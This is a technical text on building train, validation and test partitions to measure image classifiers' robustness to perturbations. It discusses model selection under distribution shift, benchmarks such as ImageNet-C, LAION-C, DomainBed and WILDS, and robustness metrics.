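Limiting noise alone is not enough, because other alterations can have a similar effect. In a paper on the LAION-C benchmark, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) cite earlier evidence that some augmentations raised scores on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. Strong noise also does not count as light perturbation just because it is rare. If one training image in a hundred is at s = 10, the model has still been trained on the test conditions. The rules can require a complete list of augmentations, with their strengths, and a second model trained without them. The difference between the two models' scores at the test severity then estimates how much augmentation contributed.

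The benefit of augmentation is hard to predict. Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. They tested the methods on misleading correlations and on attribute values that were rare in or missing from the training data. A standard set of simple augmentations generally helped, while three more elaborate recipes had mixed results. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of synthetic objects but hurt performance on pictures of cells, perhaps because colour carries information there. They conclude that an augmentation helps when it imitates real variation in the data. With less training data, hand-designed augmentation performed poorly, but pretraining still helped.

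A learned augmentation, in which a second network redraws each image with a different value of the unwanted attribute, worked best under misleading correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet was the most consistent method when values were rare and among the best when they were missing, but it was not the best for the cell images or wildlife camera photographs. Most of these experiments used a clean validation set, so the best settings might have been different with a shifted one.

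### What counts as clean

Wiles and colleagues suggest that pretraining works because the network has already learned to ignore changes in properties such as scale, position and colour. If so, the robustness comes from exposure to those changes during pretraining. A model should therefore be called clean-trained only if its pretraining data was clean too. For example, a network fine-tuned on clean images of digits doesn't qualify if its pretraining data included grainy photographs.

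The same problem arose in 2001, when Droppo and colleagues added SPLICE to the recogniser trained on clean speech. The average error fell from 39.9 to 16.2 per cent, but SPLICE had learned its corrections from pairs of clean and noisy recordings. The published table lists the result under clean training, which is accurate for the recogniser but not for the whole system.

When a model is trained on images from the web, hardly anyone knows how many of them were perturbed. This matters for CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions and is among the models tested on the noisy digits. Li, Klein and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is no longer new to such models. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web images, for the names of the benchmark's corruptions and easily found similar noisy, blurred and compressed pictures.

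LAION-C contains six artificial distortions that were expected to be rare on the web, each at five levels. The table gives accuracy on a 16-category task, averaged over the five levels. The network is a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION images, tested before and after fine-tuning on these distortions.

| Distortion | What it does | Network before | Network after | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
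| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Displaces blocks of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% |
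| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% |

The network scored 99.8 per cent on undistorted images before fine-tuning and 99.2 per cent after. The gains on distorted images therefore measure how much of the original loss came from unfamiliarity with the distortions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the strongest vertical lines from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent, so nearly all the information needed was still in the picture. On the strongest mosaic, accuracy rose only from 14.7 to 47.7 per cent, which suggests that the tiles destroyed much of that information. Fine-tuned networks may also exploit cues that people would not use, such as traces of the background.

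The evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C is reasonable but indirect. Li, Klein and colleagues compared the image features that a network extracts from each benchmark with those it extracts from LAION. LAION-C was at a distance of about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C at about 40. However, heavier damage could produce a larger distance even if both types of damage were equally rare on the web. They also point out that models find LAION-C harder, but this argument is partly circular because they selected the distortions and set the levels to be hard for models of the time.

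Changing the benchmark also affects which model looks best. Among 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Assuming no ties, about one pair of models in six swapped order. These figures don't show how large the selection regret would be.

The best model in the 2025 comparison averaged 67.5 per cent on LAION-C, ahead of the best human observer at 55.2 per cent. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent. A small network trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9 per cent, but it differed from the leading models in size and design as well as training data.

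Some of the leading models may have had a subtler form of exposure, because their pretraining hid parts of each image and had the network fill them in. Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that this helps with pictures covered by stickers or shapes, but the evidence is mixed. BEiT-v2, which also learned from masked images, scored 43.8 per cent on stickers, well above the network in the table, but only 11.8 per cent on geometric shapes. If masking helps, a pretraining method can make a model robust to a perturbation that appears nowhere in its image collection.

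For small problems such as the noisy digits, developers can avoid the uncertainty by training every candidate from scratch. For larger ones, they can list the known pretraining data and methods, and describe the training partition as "clean fine-tuning" when they cannot rule out earlier exposure. They can also test on a perturbation devised after the pretraining images were collected. This does not guarantee novelty, since two of LAION-C's six distortions resemble corruptions that other researchers published in 2019.

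## The validation partition: choosing a model on moderately perturbed data

In the noisy-digit example, developers use data at s = 4 to choose among the trained models, then test the chosen model at s = 10. Researchers disagree about whether shifted data are better than clean data for choosing a model, and experiments have supported both views.

### The selection procedure

With K candidates, the procedure has five steps:

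1. Train the candidates h₁, …, h_K on the training partition.
2. Measure each candidate's error on the validation partition, here the share of digits at s = 4 that it misreads.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest error, and settle ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the smaller network.
4. Freeze the chosen model, including its parameters and any threshold.
5. Run the frozen model once on the test partition and report its error.

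Step 4 rules out retraining on the training and validation data together, which developers often do after choosing the hyperparameters. In a graded split, this would put digits at s = 4 into the training data. The test would then measure generalization from s = 4 to s = 10, using a model that nobody had scored.

The procedure can select the training method, hyperparameters and stopping time together. With 20 hyperparameter settings and 50 checkpoints for each, there are 1,000 candidates to compare.

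Developers also use validation data to set thresholds, and a threshold can fail at a higher severity even if the ranking of the models holds. An example is the earlier program that tells 3s from 8s by adding a fine and a coarse measurement, when it is trained at s = 1. If its weights sum to one, its score averages +1 for 8s and −1 for 3s. The developers want it to mistake at most 5 per cent of 3s for 8s, so they raise the cut-off from 0 to 0.47, which just meets that limit at s = 4. At s = 10 the scores are more spread out, and the program mistakes 24 per cent of 3s for 8s. It is still better than the version trained on clean digits. With the cut-off at 0, its error is 13 per cent at s = 4 and 32 per cent at s = 10, compared with 17 and 35 per cent for the version trained on clean digits.

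The same problem affects models that abstain when their confidence is low. Koh and colleagues note that keeping the abstention rate at the desired level is hard under distribution shift. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats sampling error and distribution shift as separate problems for such models. A larger validation partition helps developers estimate a threshold more precisely but doesn't correct for the shift. Developers should therefore report both whether they chose the right model and how far a frozen threshold missed its target.

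### Four sources of validation data

Many experiments on this question divide data into domains by source, such as hospital, camera or drawing style. The table compares four selection rules.

| Rule | Validation data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Clean validation | Unused examples from the training distribution | The best candidate in training conditions is also the best in test conditions |
| Leave one domain out | Each training domain in turn, scored with models trained on the others | The test domain differs from the training domains much as they differ from each other |
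| Intermediate shift | Examples shifted less than the test data | The best candidate under moderate shift is also the best under heavy shift |
| Oracle selection | Examples from the test distribution | Labelled test data are available |

A graded split validates on an intermediate shift, and a later section derives the condition under which its assumption holds. The shift can also come from a real environment, as in a clinical study covered later. Leaving one domain out would be a weak substitute in the digit example, where the training domains are s = 0 and s = 1. One model would train on clean digits and be scored on faintly noisy ones, and the other would do the reverse, so neither score would be a good predictor of performance at s = 10.

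### How the rule changed the results in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared three of these rules: clean validation, leaving one domain out and oracle selection. It introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets and nine training methods. One method was ordinary training, which minimizes average error over all the training examples, and the other eight were designed to help with unfamiliar domains. The experiments covered 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. The whole study was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks.

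Unlimited oracle selection would make the comparison meaningless, because developers could train on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allowed each method 20 queries, one for each hyperparameter setting. They trained every network for the same number of steps and scored only the final checkpoint, since early stopping would have needed more queries. The oracle results can be too optimistic, because they use test data, or too pessimistic, because the query limit restricts the number of candidate models.

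The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a specialised method for finding features that have the same relation to the label in every training domain. Colored MNIST is a set of coloured digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, seven datasets | Best specialised method, seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
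|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Under each rule, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. But on Colored MNIST, IRM was no better than ordinary training under clean validation and almost 12 points better under oracle selection. Comparing IRM tuned with the oracle to ordinary training tuned on clean data would show a gain of 18 points, more than a third of it due to giving only IRM the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

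With ordinary training, clean validation did 3.2 points better than leaving one domain out. Most of this gap comes from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, the average gap was 0.8 points.

Later work has not shown that leaving one domain out is a good way to choose a model. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, used two datasets to design a combined rule and two others to test it. The rule takes 64 hyperparameter settings, keeps the 16 with the best clean validation scores, and then leaves out each training domain in turn. It chooses the setting with the highest average score on the omitted domains, after subtracting a penalty for variation in those scores. Zaveri fixed the rule before looking at the test datasets, which are wildlife photographs from four locations and pictures of the interiors of ten car models.

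The rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.097 points over clean validation, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five test domains and worse on nine. In all 14 cases, the search found a setting that scored better on the omitted training domains than the one chosen by clean validation, but this score was a poor guide to accuracy on the test domain.

One possible reason is that leaving out a domain for validation also removes it from the training data. With three training domains, each scoring model learns from two, while the final model learns from all three. Zaveri's experiments can't separate this effect from the value of validating on an unfamiliar domain. The domains also differ in kind, such as one car model and another, so the experiments are weak evidence about validating at an intermediate severity of the same perturbation.

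### Shifted validation sets in WILDS

*WILDS*, the collection of real-world shifts by Koh and colleagues, has separate shifted validation sets that are not used in training. For the wildlife photographs, the training data come from 243 cameras, the shifted validation set from 32 other cameras, and the test set from another 48. A clean validation set contains photographs that the training cameras took on other days. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, so the shift is no milder in the validation set than in the test set. The satellite images are split by year, which is closer to a graded split.

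Koh and colleagues tuned hyperparameters for six tasks on each kind of validation set and compared the results on shifted test data. Each task has its own performance measure, and higher values are better.

| Task | What is new in the test data | Tuned on clean validation | Tuned on shifted validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming wildlife species | Cameras | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Detecting tumours | Hospital | 65.8 | 70.3 |
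| Classifying land use | Years | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Countries | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Predicting ratings from reviews | Reviewers | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Completing code | Code repositories | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Shifted validation was never worse and was sometimes better, though the evidence for a benefit is modest. The largest gain, 4.5 points for tumours, is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, about 5 to 6 points. Choosing a model on shifted data also lowered accuracy on the training hospitals from 98.7 to 93.2 per cent.

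This result differs from that of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may matter, because *WILDS* tends to have many, while DomainBed has a few that can be very different, such as photographs and cartoons. The procedures also differ in that *WILDS* developers test the same network they score on the validation data, so shifted validation doesn't require training on fewer domains. A graded split has the same advantage, but it reserves labelled data that could have been used for training.

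### Making a shifted validation set from clean images

Developers with only one training domain can create the shift themselves. In *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024) altered clean validation images with 76 augmentations from a software library. These fall into ten groups: arithmetic (changes to pixel values, such as added noise), artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather. Each image received one random augmentation from each group, so the augmented set was ten times as large as the original. They created the set once and used it throughout. They included every augmentation in the library to avoid tailoring the set to particular test data.

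The augmentations also make good training data, but a model trained on them could get a high validation score without being any better on an unfamiliar shift. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore split the ten groups in half, trained with one half and validated with the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the two scores. When they skipped this step, validation overestimated the performance of methods trained on the augmentations. One method from earlier work scored too high even in the main comparison, probably because its training procedure includes some of the same augmentations.

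The augmented scores predicted test accuracy much better than the clean ones. In one comparison, networks trained on photographs or other realistic images were tested on paintings, cartoons, clip art or sketches. Across several published methods and one of the researchers' own, clean validation accuracy had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy, while augmented validation accuracy had a strong positive one. On PACS, the smaller of the two datasets, the method that scored highest on augmented images was 22.2 points more accurate on the test data than the one that scored highest on clean images. Clean scores were poor predictors partly because they were all close to the maximum on easy tasks; with one network, seven variants tied for first place.

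The main experiment used more than 4,500 trained models across seven combinations of dataset and network. For each combination, the researchers used the validation set to choose the learning rate and to choose among their own variants. The table shows the test accuracy of the chosen model, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Clean validation | Augmented validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
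| PACS, small vision transformer | 68.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.8 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| NICO++ (objects in varied surroundings), ResNet-18 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Digits, LeNet | 72.5 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours), ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

On average, augmented validation improved accuracy by 8.6 points over clean validation, a relative gain of 15.4 per cent, and reached over 98 per cent of the oracle's accuracy. The extra images don't explain the gain, because an augmented set of the original size was also much better than the clean one.

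The gain depended on which setting the developers were choosing. It averaged 1.0 point, or 1.6 per cent in relative terms, for the learning rate alone, and was 2.3 points for a setting that controls how much the network learns from the outlines of objects. This makes sense because a bad learning rate also hurts performance on clean images, whereas relying on texture instead of shape may not. In a wider set of 21 comparisons, validating on clean images gave the better learning rate six times, but never by more than 0.4 points.

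These results support validation on constructed shifts, with two reservations. First, most of the candidates were variants of one approach, and the choice was often between training with and without augmentation. Learning from five groups of augmentations may help with the other five, so the validation set may favour augmented training more than some real shifts would. Second, the study varied the kind of alteration but didn't grade its severity, so it doesn't show whether a model for heavy noise can be chosen well using moderate noise.

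### Reweighting clean data

Another approach keeps the clean validation examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the test data. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed this in 2007 as importance-weighted cross-validation. Let p_S(x) be the probability density of input x in the source data, from which the training and validation examples come, and p_T(x) its density in the target data, on which the model will be used. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for networks that stand in for physical simulations, states the underlying identity. For a model h with loss ℓ,

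E_T[ℓ(h(x), y)] = E_S[β(x)·ℓ(h(x), y)], where β(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

The left side is the average loss on the target data. On the right, the weight β replaces the source density with the target density. The identity requires covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same.

To use it, developers divide n labelled source examples into several equal folds. They train the model once for each fold, leaving that fold out, and score it on the omitted examples. The estimated target loss is

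(1/n) Σ β(xᵢ)·ℓ(h₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h₋ᵢ is the model trained without the fold that contains example i. They repeat this for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest estimate. Estimating β takes no target labels, but it does take unlabelled target inputs, which a graded split withholds.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the source photographs are bright and 10 per cent dark, while 70 per cent of the target photographs are dark. A bright photograph then has a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and a dark one 0.7/0.1 = 7. Model A misclassifies 2 per cent of bright photographs and 40 per cent of dark ones. Model B misclassifies 6 per cent of bright photographs and 20 per cent of dark ones. On the unweighted source data, A looks better, with an error of 5.8 per cent against 7.4 for B. The weighted estimates are 28.6 per cent for A and 15.8 for B, which equal their errors on the target data.

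If the source contained no dark photographs, the method would fail, because there would be nothing to give extra weight to and no information about how either model handles the dark. Mathematically, p_S(x) would be zero where p_T(x) is not, so β would be undefined and the identity would no longer hold. A few dark photographs would help only a little. If they made up 1 per cent of 1,000 validation images, ten photographs would determine 70 per cent of the estimate.

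The digits at s = 10 are an extreme case, because noise at s = 1 has a negligible probability of producing an image that looks like one at s = 10. Ignoring clipping, a typical image of a known digit at s = 1 has a weight of roughly 10⁻⁶¹⁵ when the target is s = 10. Nearly all the weight is on images that the source data will never contain. Reweighting can therefore correct for a change in the mix of familiar conditions, but it can't replace perturbed validation data when the test conditions are new.

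It also fails if the relation between input and label changes, for example when a misleading colour becomes associated with the opposite label. *Transductive Model Selection under Prior Probability Shift* (2025) handles a different shift, a change in how common each class is. It predicts each candidate model's accuracy on a particular batch of unlabelled data and chooses the best model for that batch.

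### Should validation data reveal the shift?

The main argument for clean validation is that it gives developers no information about the test conditions. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that if the test distribution is meant to be unknown, the validation data should come from the training distribution. They measured the information leaked by oracle selection as its gain in test accuracy over clean validation. For photographs of objects on grass, outdoors and in water, using oracle selection to choose a separate model for each setting raised average accuracy from 74.28 to 75.54 per cent, a leak of 1.26 points. When one model had to serve all three settings, the leak fell to 0.72 points, and in a second group of settings it fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

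Validation at a moderate severity leaks less information than this, but it still leaks some. Developers can see from digits at s = 4 that the problem will be noise and not, say, rotation. A good result at s = 10 then shows that they can choose well when they know what kind of perturbation to expect, but not that they could have prepared for an unknown one.

Validation on clean data can favour models that rely on features the shift makes unreliable. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a model must assign signals to one of two classes. Each signal has a low-frequency and a high-frequency component. In the training data, the low frequency indicates the correct class 85 per cent of the time on average, and the high frequency 75 per cent. In the test data, the low frequency is right only 10 per cent of the time, while the high frequency is still right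 75 per cent of the time. A model that uses the low frequency would therefore score higher on clean validation data than one that uses the high frequency, but would be wrong on 90 per cent of the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on the low frequency and had a test accuracy of 9.8 per cent.

An intermediate validation set would lead to the right choice of model only if the shift were large enough. If the low frequency gave the correct answer 50 per cent of the time in validation, we would select the model that uses the high frequency, but at 80 per cent we would still select the wrong model.

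Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*. A network turns an input into a set of features, then classifies them. They consider the smallest possible difference in features between familiar and unfamiliar domains when classification error must stay within a given limit. They prove that, with the classifier fixed, tightening the limit never reduces this smallest difference and may increase it. Choosing the model with the lowest clean validation error may therefore favour features that differ between domains.

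Their alternative first discards candidates with very low or very high classification loss, then scores each remaining one by 0.8 times its classification loss plus 0.2 times the difference in features between the training domains. They tried it with 12 training methods on three datasets, and it chose a better model than clean validation for seven, eight and nine of the methods. But the gains were unreliable. On the dataset with seven wins, average accuracy fell from 84.4 to 84.0 per cent. On the hardest domain of Colored MNIST, a two-way task, the best result was 15.6 per cent, far worse than guessing.

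### Overfitting the validation partition

Even well-chosen validation data become less reliable with repeated use, because choosing the best of many candidates favours those that scored well by luck. Suppose that 100 candidates all have a true error of 14 per cent at s = 4 and make their mistakes independently. The best of them will typically appear to have an error of about 11 per cent on 1,000 validation digits, or about 13 per cent on 10,000. Real candidates tend to misclassify the same digits, which reduces the effect.

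An optimistic score does not harm model selection if the candidates are equally good, but a worse candidate can also outscore a better one by chance. Nagarsekar and colleagues distinguish this error, which more validation data would make rarer, from a rank reversal that the shift itself causes.

Recent evidence suggests that luck often has only a small effect in searches of moderate size. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on two image-style benchmarks and three language tasks. For each network design, they tried 30 random settings and repeated the search 30 times with new data splits. They then compared the setting with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. Tuning on the test set inflated the results on every benchmark, but the inflation was often small compared with other sources of variation,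 such as the data split. Both procedures often led to the same model, and the ranking of the designs hardly changed.

This doesn't make it safe to tune on the test partition of a graded split. In these experiments, the validation and test sets came from the same distribution, so tuning on the test set could exploit only chance features of the sample. In a graded split, it would also reveal how the candidates behave under heavy noise, which the design is meant to withhold. A search over thousands of checkpoints is also more likely than a search over 30 settings to select a candidate that scores well by chance.

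Developers can limit overfitting by searching on one half of the validation partition and choosing among the best few candidates on the other half. They can also score each digit under several draws of noise, which reduces the effect of chance in the noise but not in the choice of digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a technique from privacy research that adds random noise to each reported score, so that developers learn less from each one and can reuse the data more often.

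Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. When the same setting was retrained from different random starts, the typical standard deviation in test accuracy was 2.3 points on one of Zaveri's two test datasets and 1.2 points on the other. A one-point lead after a single training run is weak evidence, so it is worth retraining the leading candidates a few times before choosing.

The selection rule can itself be overfitted. Zaveri later compared clean validation with nine alternatives, repeatedly choosing the best rule on three datasets and applying it to a fourth. The chosen rules did worse than clean validation by 0.425 points on average, although each had done at least as well on the first three datasets. Developers can make the same mistake when choosing the severity of the validation partition. If they try s = 3, 4 and 5 and keep the level whose chosen model does best at s =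 10, they have used the test partition for selection and need new test data to check the result.

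## The test partition: measuring performance under heavy perturbation

The developers choose a model at s = 4, freeze it, and then test it at s = 10. The score means little if they have already seen results at that noise level, if s = 10 isn't harder than s = 4, or if the noise has wiped out the digits.

### Sealed, harder and still answerable

When the perturbation is artificial, developers have to keep the test severity, as well as the test files, out of model selection. Otherwise, they could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to their own validation digits and choose a candidate that performs well on them, which would be oracle selection even if they never opened a test file. Nobody should therefore score a candidate at s = 10 on any digits until the choice is final. Yu and colleagues also recommend testing on several unfamiliar domains, since a good score on a single one may be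 partly due to tuning on the test data.

Developers set the noise levels using pilot models, but the candidates may respond to noise differently. After choosing a candidate, developers can check this by scoring all of them on the same test digits at s = 0, 4 and 10, so that differences in handwriting don't affect the comparison. If most candidates do no worse at s = 10 than at s = 4, the test perturbation is not heavy for them.

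A test set built to be hard may be hard for only some models. ImageNet-A contains only web photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so better networks quickly closed the gap between their two scores.

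Items can also be hard without being shifted. *OODBench* (2026) compares the losses of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, on hard pictures and on shifted ones. The two losses had a correlation of −0.65 across models, whereas losses on different samples of hard pictures had correlations above 0.9. This is a reason not to use badly written but clean digits as the heavily perturbed items in the test partition.

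### Brittle models and unreadable images

A model may fail at s = 10 because it is brittle or because the noise destroyed the information it needed. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) compares networks with people to distinguish these explanations. If both do equally badly on distorted images, the images may be inherently hard to recognise. If people do better, the information is still there and the networks are failing to use it. The networks in that study matched or beat people on good-quality images but did much worse on distorted ones.

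Human performance is no longer a safe upper limit for robustness to image perturbation. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) compares 52 networks with people on 17 sets of distorted or otherwise shifted images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, and two exceeded it overall.

A second reference is a network with the same design as the chosen model but trained on digits at s = 10. If R_ref(10) is its error at that severity, the chosen model's rise in error has two parts:

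R_h(10) − R_h(0) = [R_h(10) − R_ref(10)] + [R_ref(10) − R_h(0)].

Training on heavy noise would have avoided part of the loss measured under heavy noise, and the rest remains even with such training. In the earlier example of telling 3s from 8s, the program trained at s = 1 had an error of 0.04 per cent on clean digits and 32 per cent at s = 10. The version trained at s = 10 had an error of 5 per cent at that noise level. About 27 points of the rise therefore came from relying on the wrong measurement, and 5 from the noise itself.

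If either people or the reference network can find the answer in a perturbed image, it is recoverable, but it may still be recoverable when both fail, because a better network might find it. When people fail and the reference network succeeds, as with LAION-C's vertical lines, the image holds information that people don't use.

### Measures of performance

Let A(s) = 1 − R(s) be a model's accuracy at severity s. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two models that classify digits.

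| Model | s = 0 | s = 2 | s = 4 | s = 6 | s = 8 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 99 | 97 | 93 | 70 | 35 | 20 |
| D | 91 | 80 | 70 | 62 | 54 | 49 |

Model C barely suffers up to s = 4 and then collapses. Model D is worse from the start but declines slowly. Common summaries of these curves disagree about which model is better:

| Measure | Formula | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over the noisy levels | [A(2) + A(4) + … + A(10)] / 5 | 63 | 63 |
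| Absolute drop | A(0) − A(10) | 79 points | 42 points |
| Relative drop | [A(0) − A(10)] / A(0) | 80% | 46% |
| Area under the curve, divided by its width | (1/10) ∫ A(s) ds, from 0 to 10 | 70.9 | 67.2 |
| Worst-severity accuracy | Lowest A(s) at any level | 20 | 49 |

Developers who choose at s = 4 will pick C, with a selection regret of 29 points at s = 10. The equal means do not show this. The area favours C because it includes the clean digits and gives the two ends of the scale half the weight of the other levels. It also depends on the spacing of the levels, which is a weakness when the severity numbers only rank them. If developers know roughly how often each severity will occur in use, an average weighted by those frequencies is easier to interpret.

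Neither drop is reliable for ranking models, because a program that answers "7" to every digit is right about 10 per cent of the time at any severity, so both its drops are zero.

The choice of score also matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks one model's checkpoints using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct output. On data like the training data, perplexity and the task score had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better answers. On shifted data the correlation was positive, and the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities. Choosing a checkpoint by its perplexity at s = 4 may therefore lead to poor accuracy at s = 10.

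### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs described earlier, has its own summary measure. For a model f and a corruption type c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the error rates E at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, 1, c) + … + E(f, 5, c)] / [E(AlexNet, 1, c) + … + E(AlexNet, 5, c)].

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruption types, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

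The five noisy levels in the digit example can stand in for the five severities. Suppose a baseline network misreads 25, 45, 65, 80 and 85 per cent of the digits at these levels, a sum of 300. The errors of C and D each sum to 185, so both have a corruption error of 185/300, or 62 per cent. A second version, the relative corruption error, subtracts the clean error from every term. If the baseline misreads 10 per cent of clean digits, C scores (185 − 5)/(300 − 50) = 72 per cent and D scores (185 − 45)/250 = 56 per cent. This separates the models, but D gets the better score partly because it misreads more clean digits.

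The original 2019 results include both kinds of ranking:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |

SqueezeNet beat AlexNet on clean photographs but not on corrupted ones, and the ranking of VGG-19 and ResNet-18 also reversed. Otherwise, networks that were more accurate on clean photographs were also more accurate on corrupted ones. Relative mCE hardly improved from AlexNet to the ResNets, so most of the improvement in mCE reflected better accuracy in general.

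### Accuracy on the line

This pattern extends well beyond ImageNet-C. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on data like its training data. Both axes use a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability a. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where the limits leave little room for accuracy to change.

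On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 networks on ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, the line explained 99.6 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.996). R² was 0.984 for satellite images from later years and 0.990 for fog on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In detailed tests on CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

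Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. Two classes have Gaussian measurements around opposite means, and the shift multiplies the distance between the means by α and the spread by γ. It also moves the means in a random direction, which has little effect when there are many measurements. Then every linear classifier trained without knowledge of the shift satisfies, approximately,

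Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy).

At α/γ = 0.5, models with original accuracies of 97.7 and 99.9 per cent fall to about 84 and 94 per cent, but their ranking does not change. When a trend is this tight, clean validation data are enough to select a good model, and moderately perturbed data add little.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the kind of perturbation in the digit example, is one of the clearest exceptions, with an R² of only 0.44. Pixel noise has the same strength in every direction, while photographs naturally vary much more in some directions than in others. Noise therefore most harms classifiers that rely on measurements with little natural variation, like the fine measurement of the 3s and 8s. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The trend is not always weak under noise, since it was tighter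 on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version for every corruption.

A high R² can also mislead when the models range from very poor to very good, because selection mostly concerns the few at the top. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 706 models trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Most shifts gave a strong linear trend, but noise, fog and contrast gave weaker ones, and these weakened further when the poorer models were left out. One strong model lost 46 points of accuracy under attack when the images also had Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. It fell from 22nd to 57th in the overall ranking.

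### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the trend to separate robustness from general accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above the trend:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

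For example, one model's accuracy might fall from 80 to 75 per cent on the shifted data, and another's from 90 to 76. If ordinary models with the same standard accuracies score 68 and 79 per cent on the shifted data, the first model has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3. The second is still more accurate after the shift, so it is the better choice for developers who only need accuracy on the shifted data.

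For this reason Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when developers add a robustness method to an existing model. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test that takes the worst of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. They lost so much accuracy overall that ordinary networks still did better on this test.

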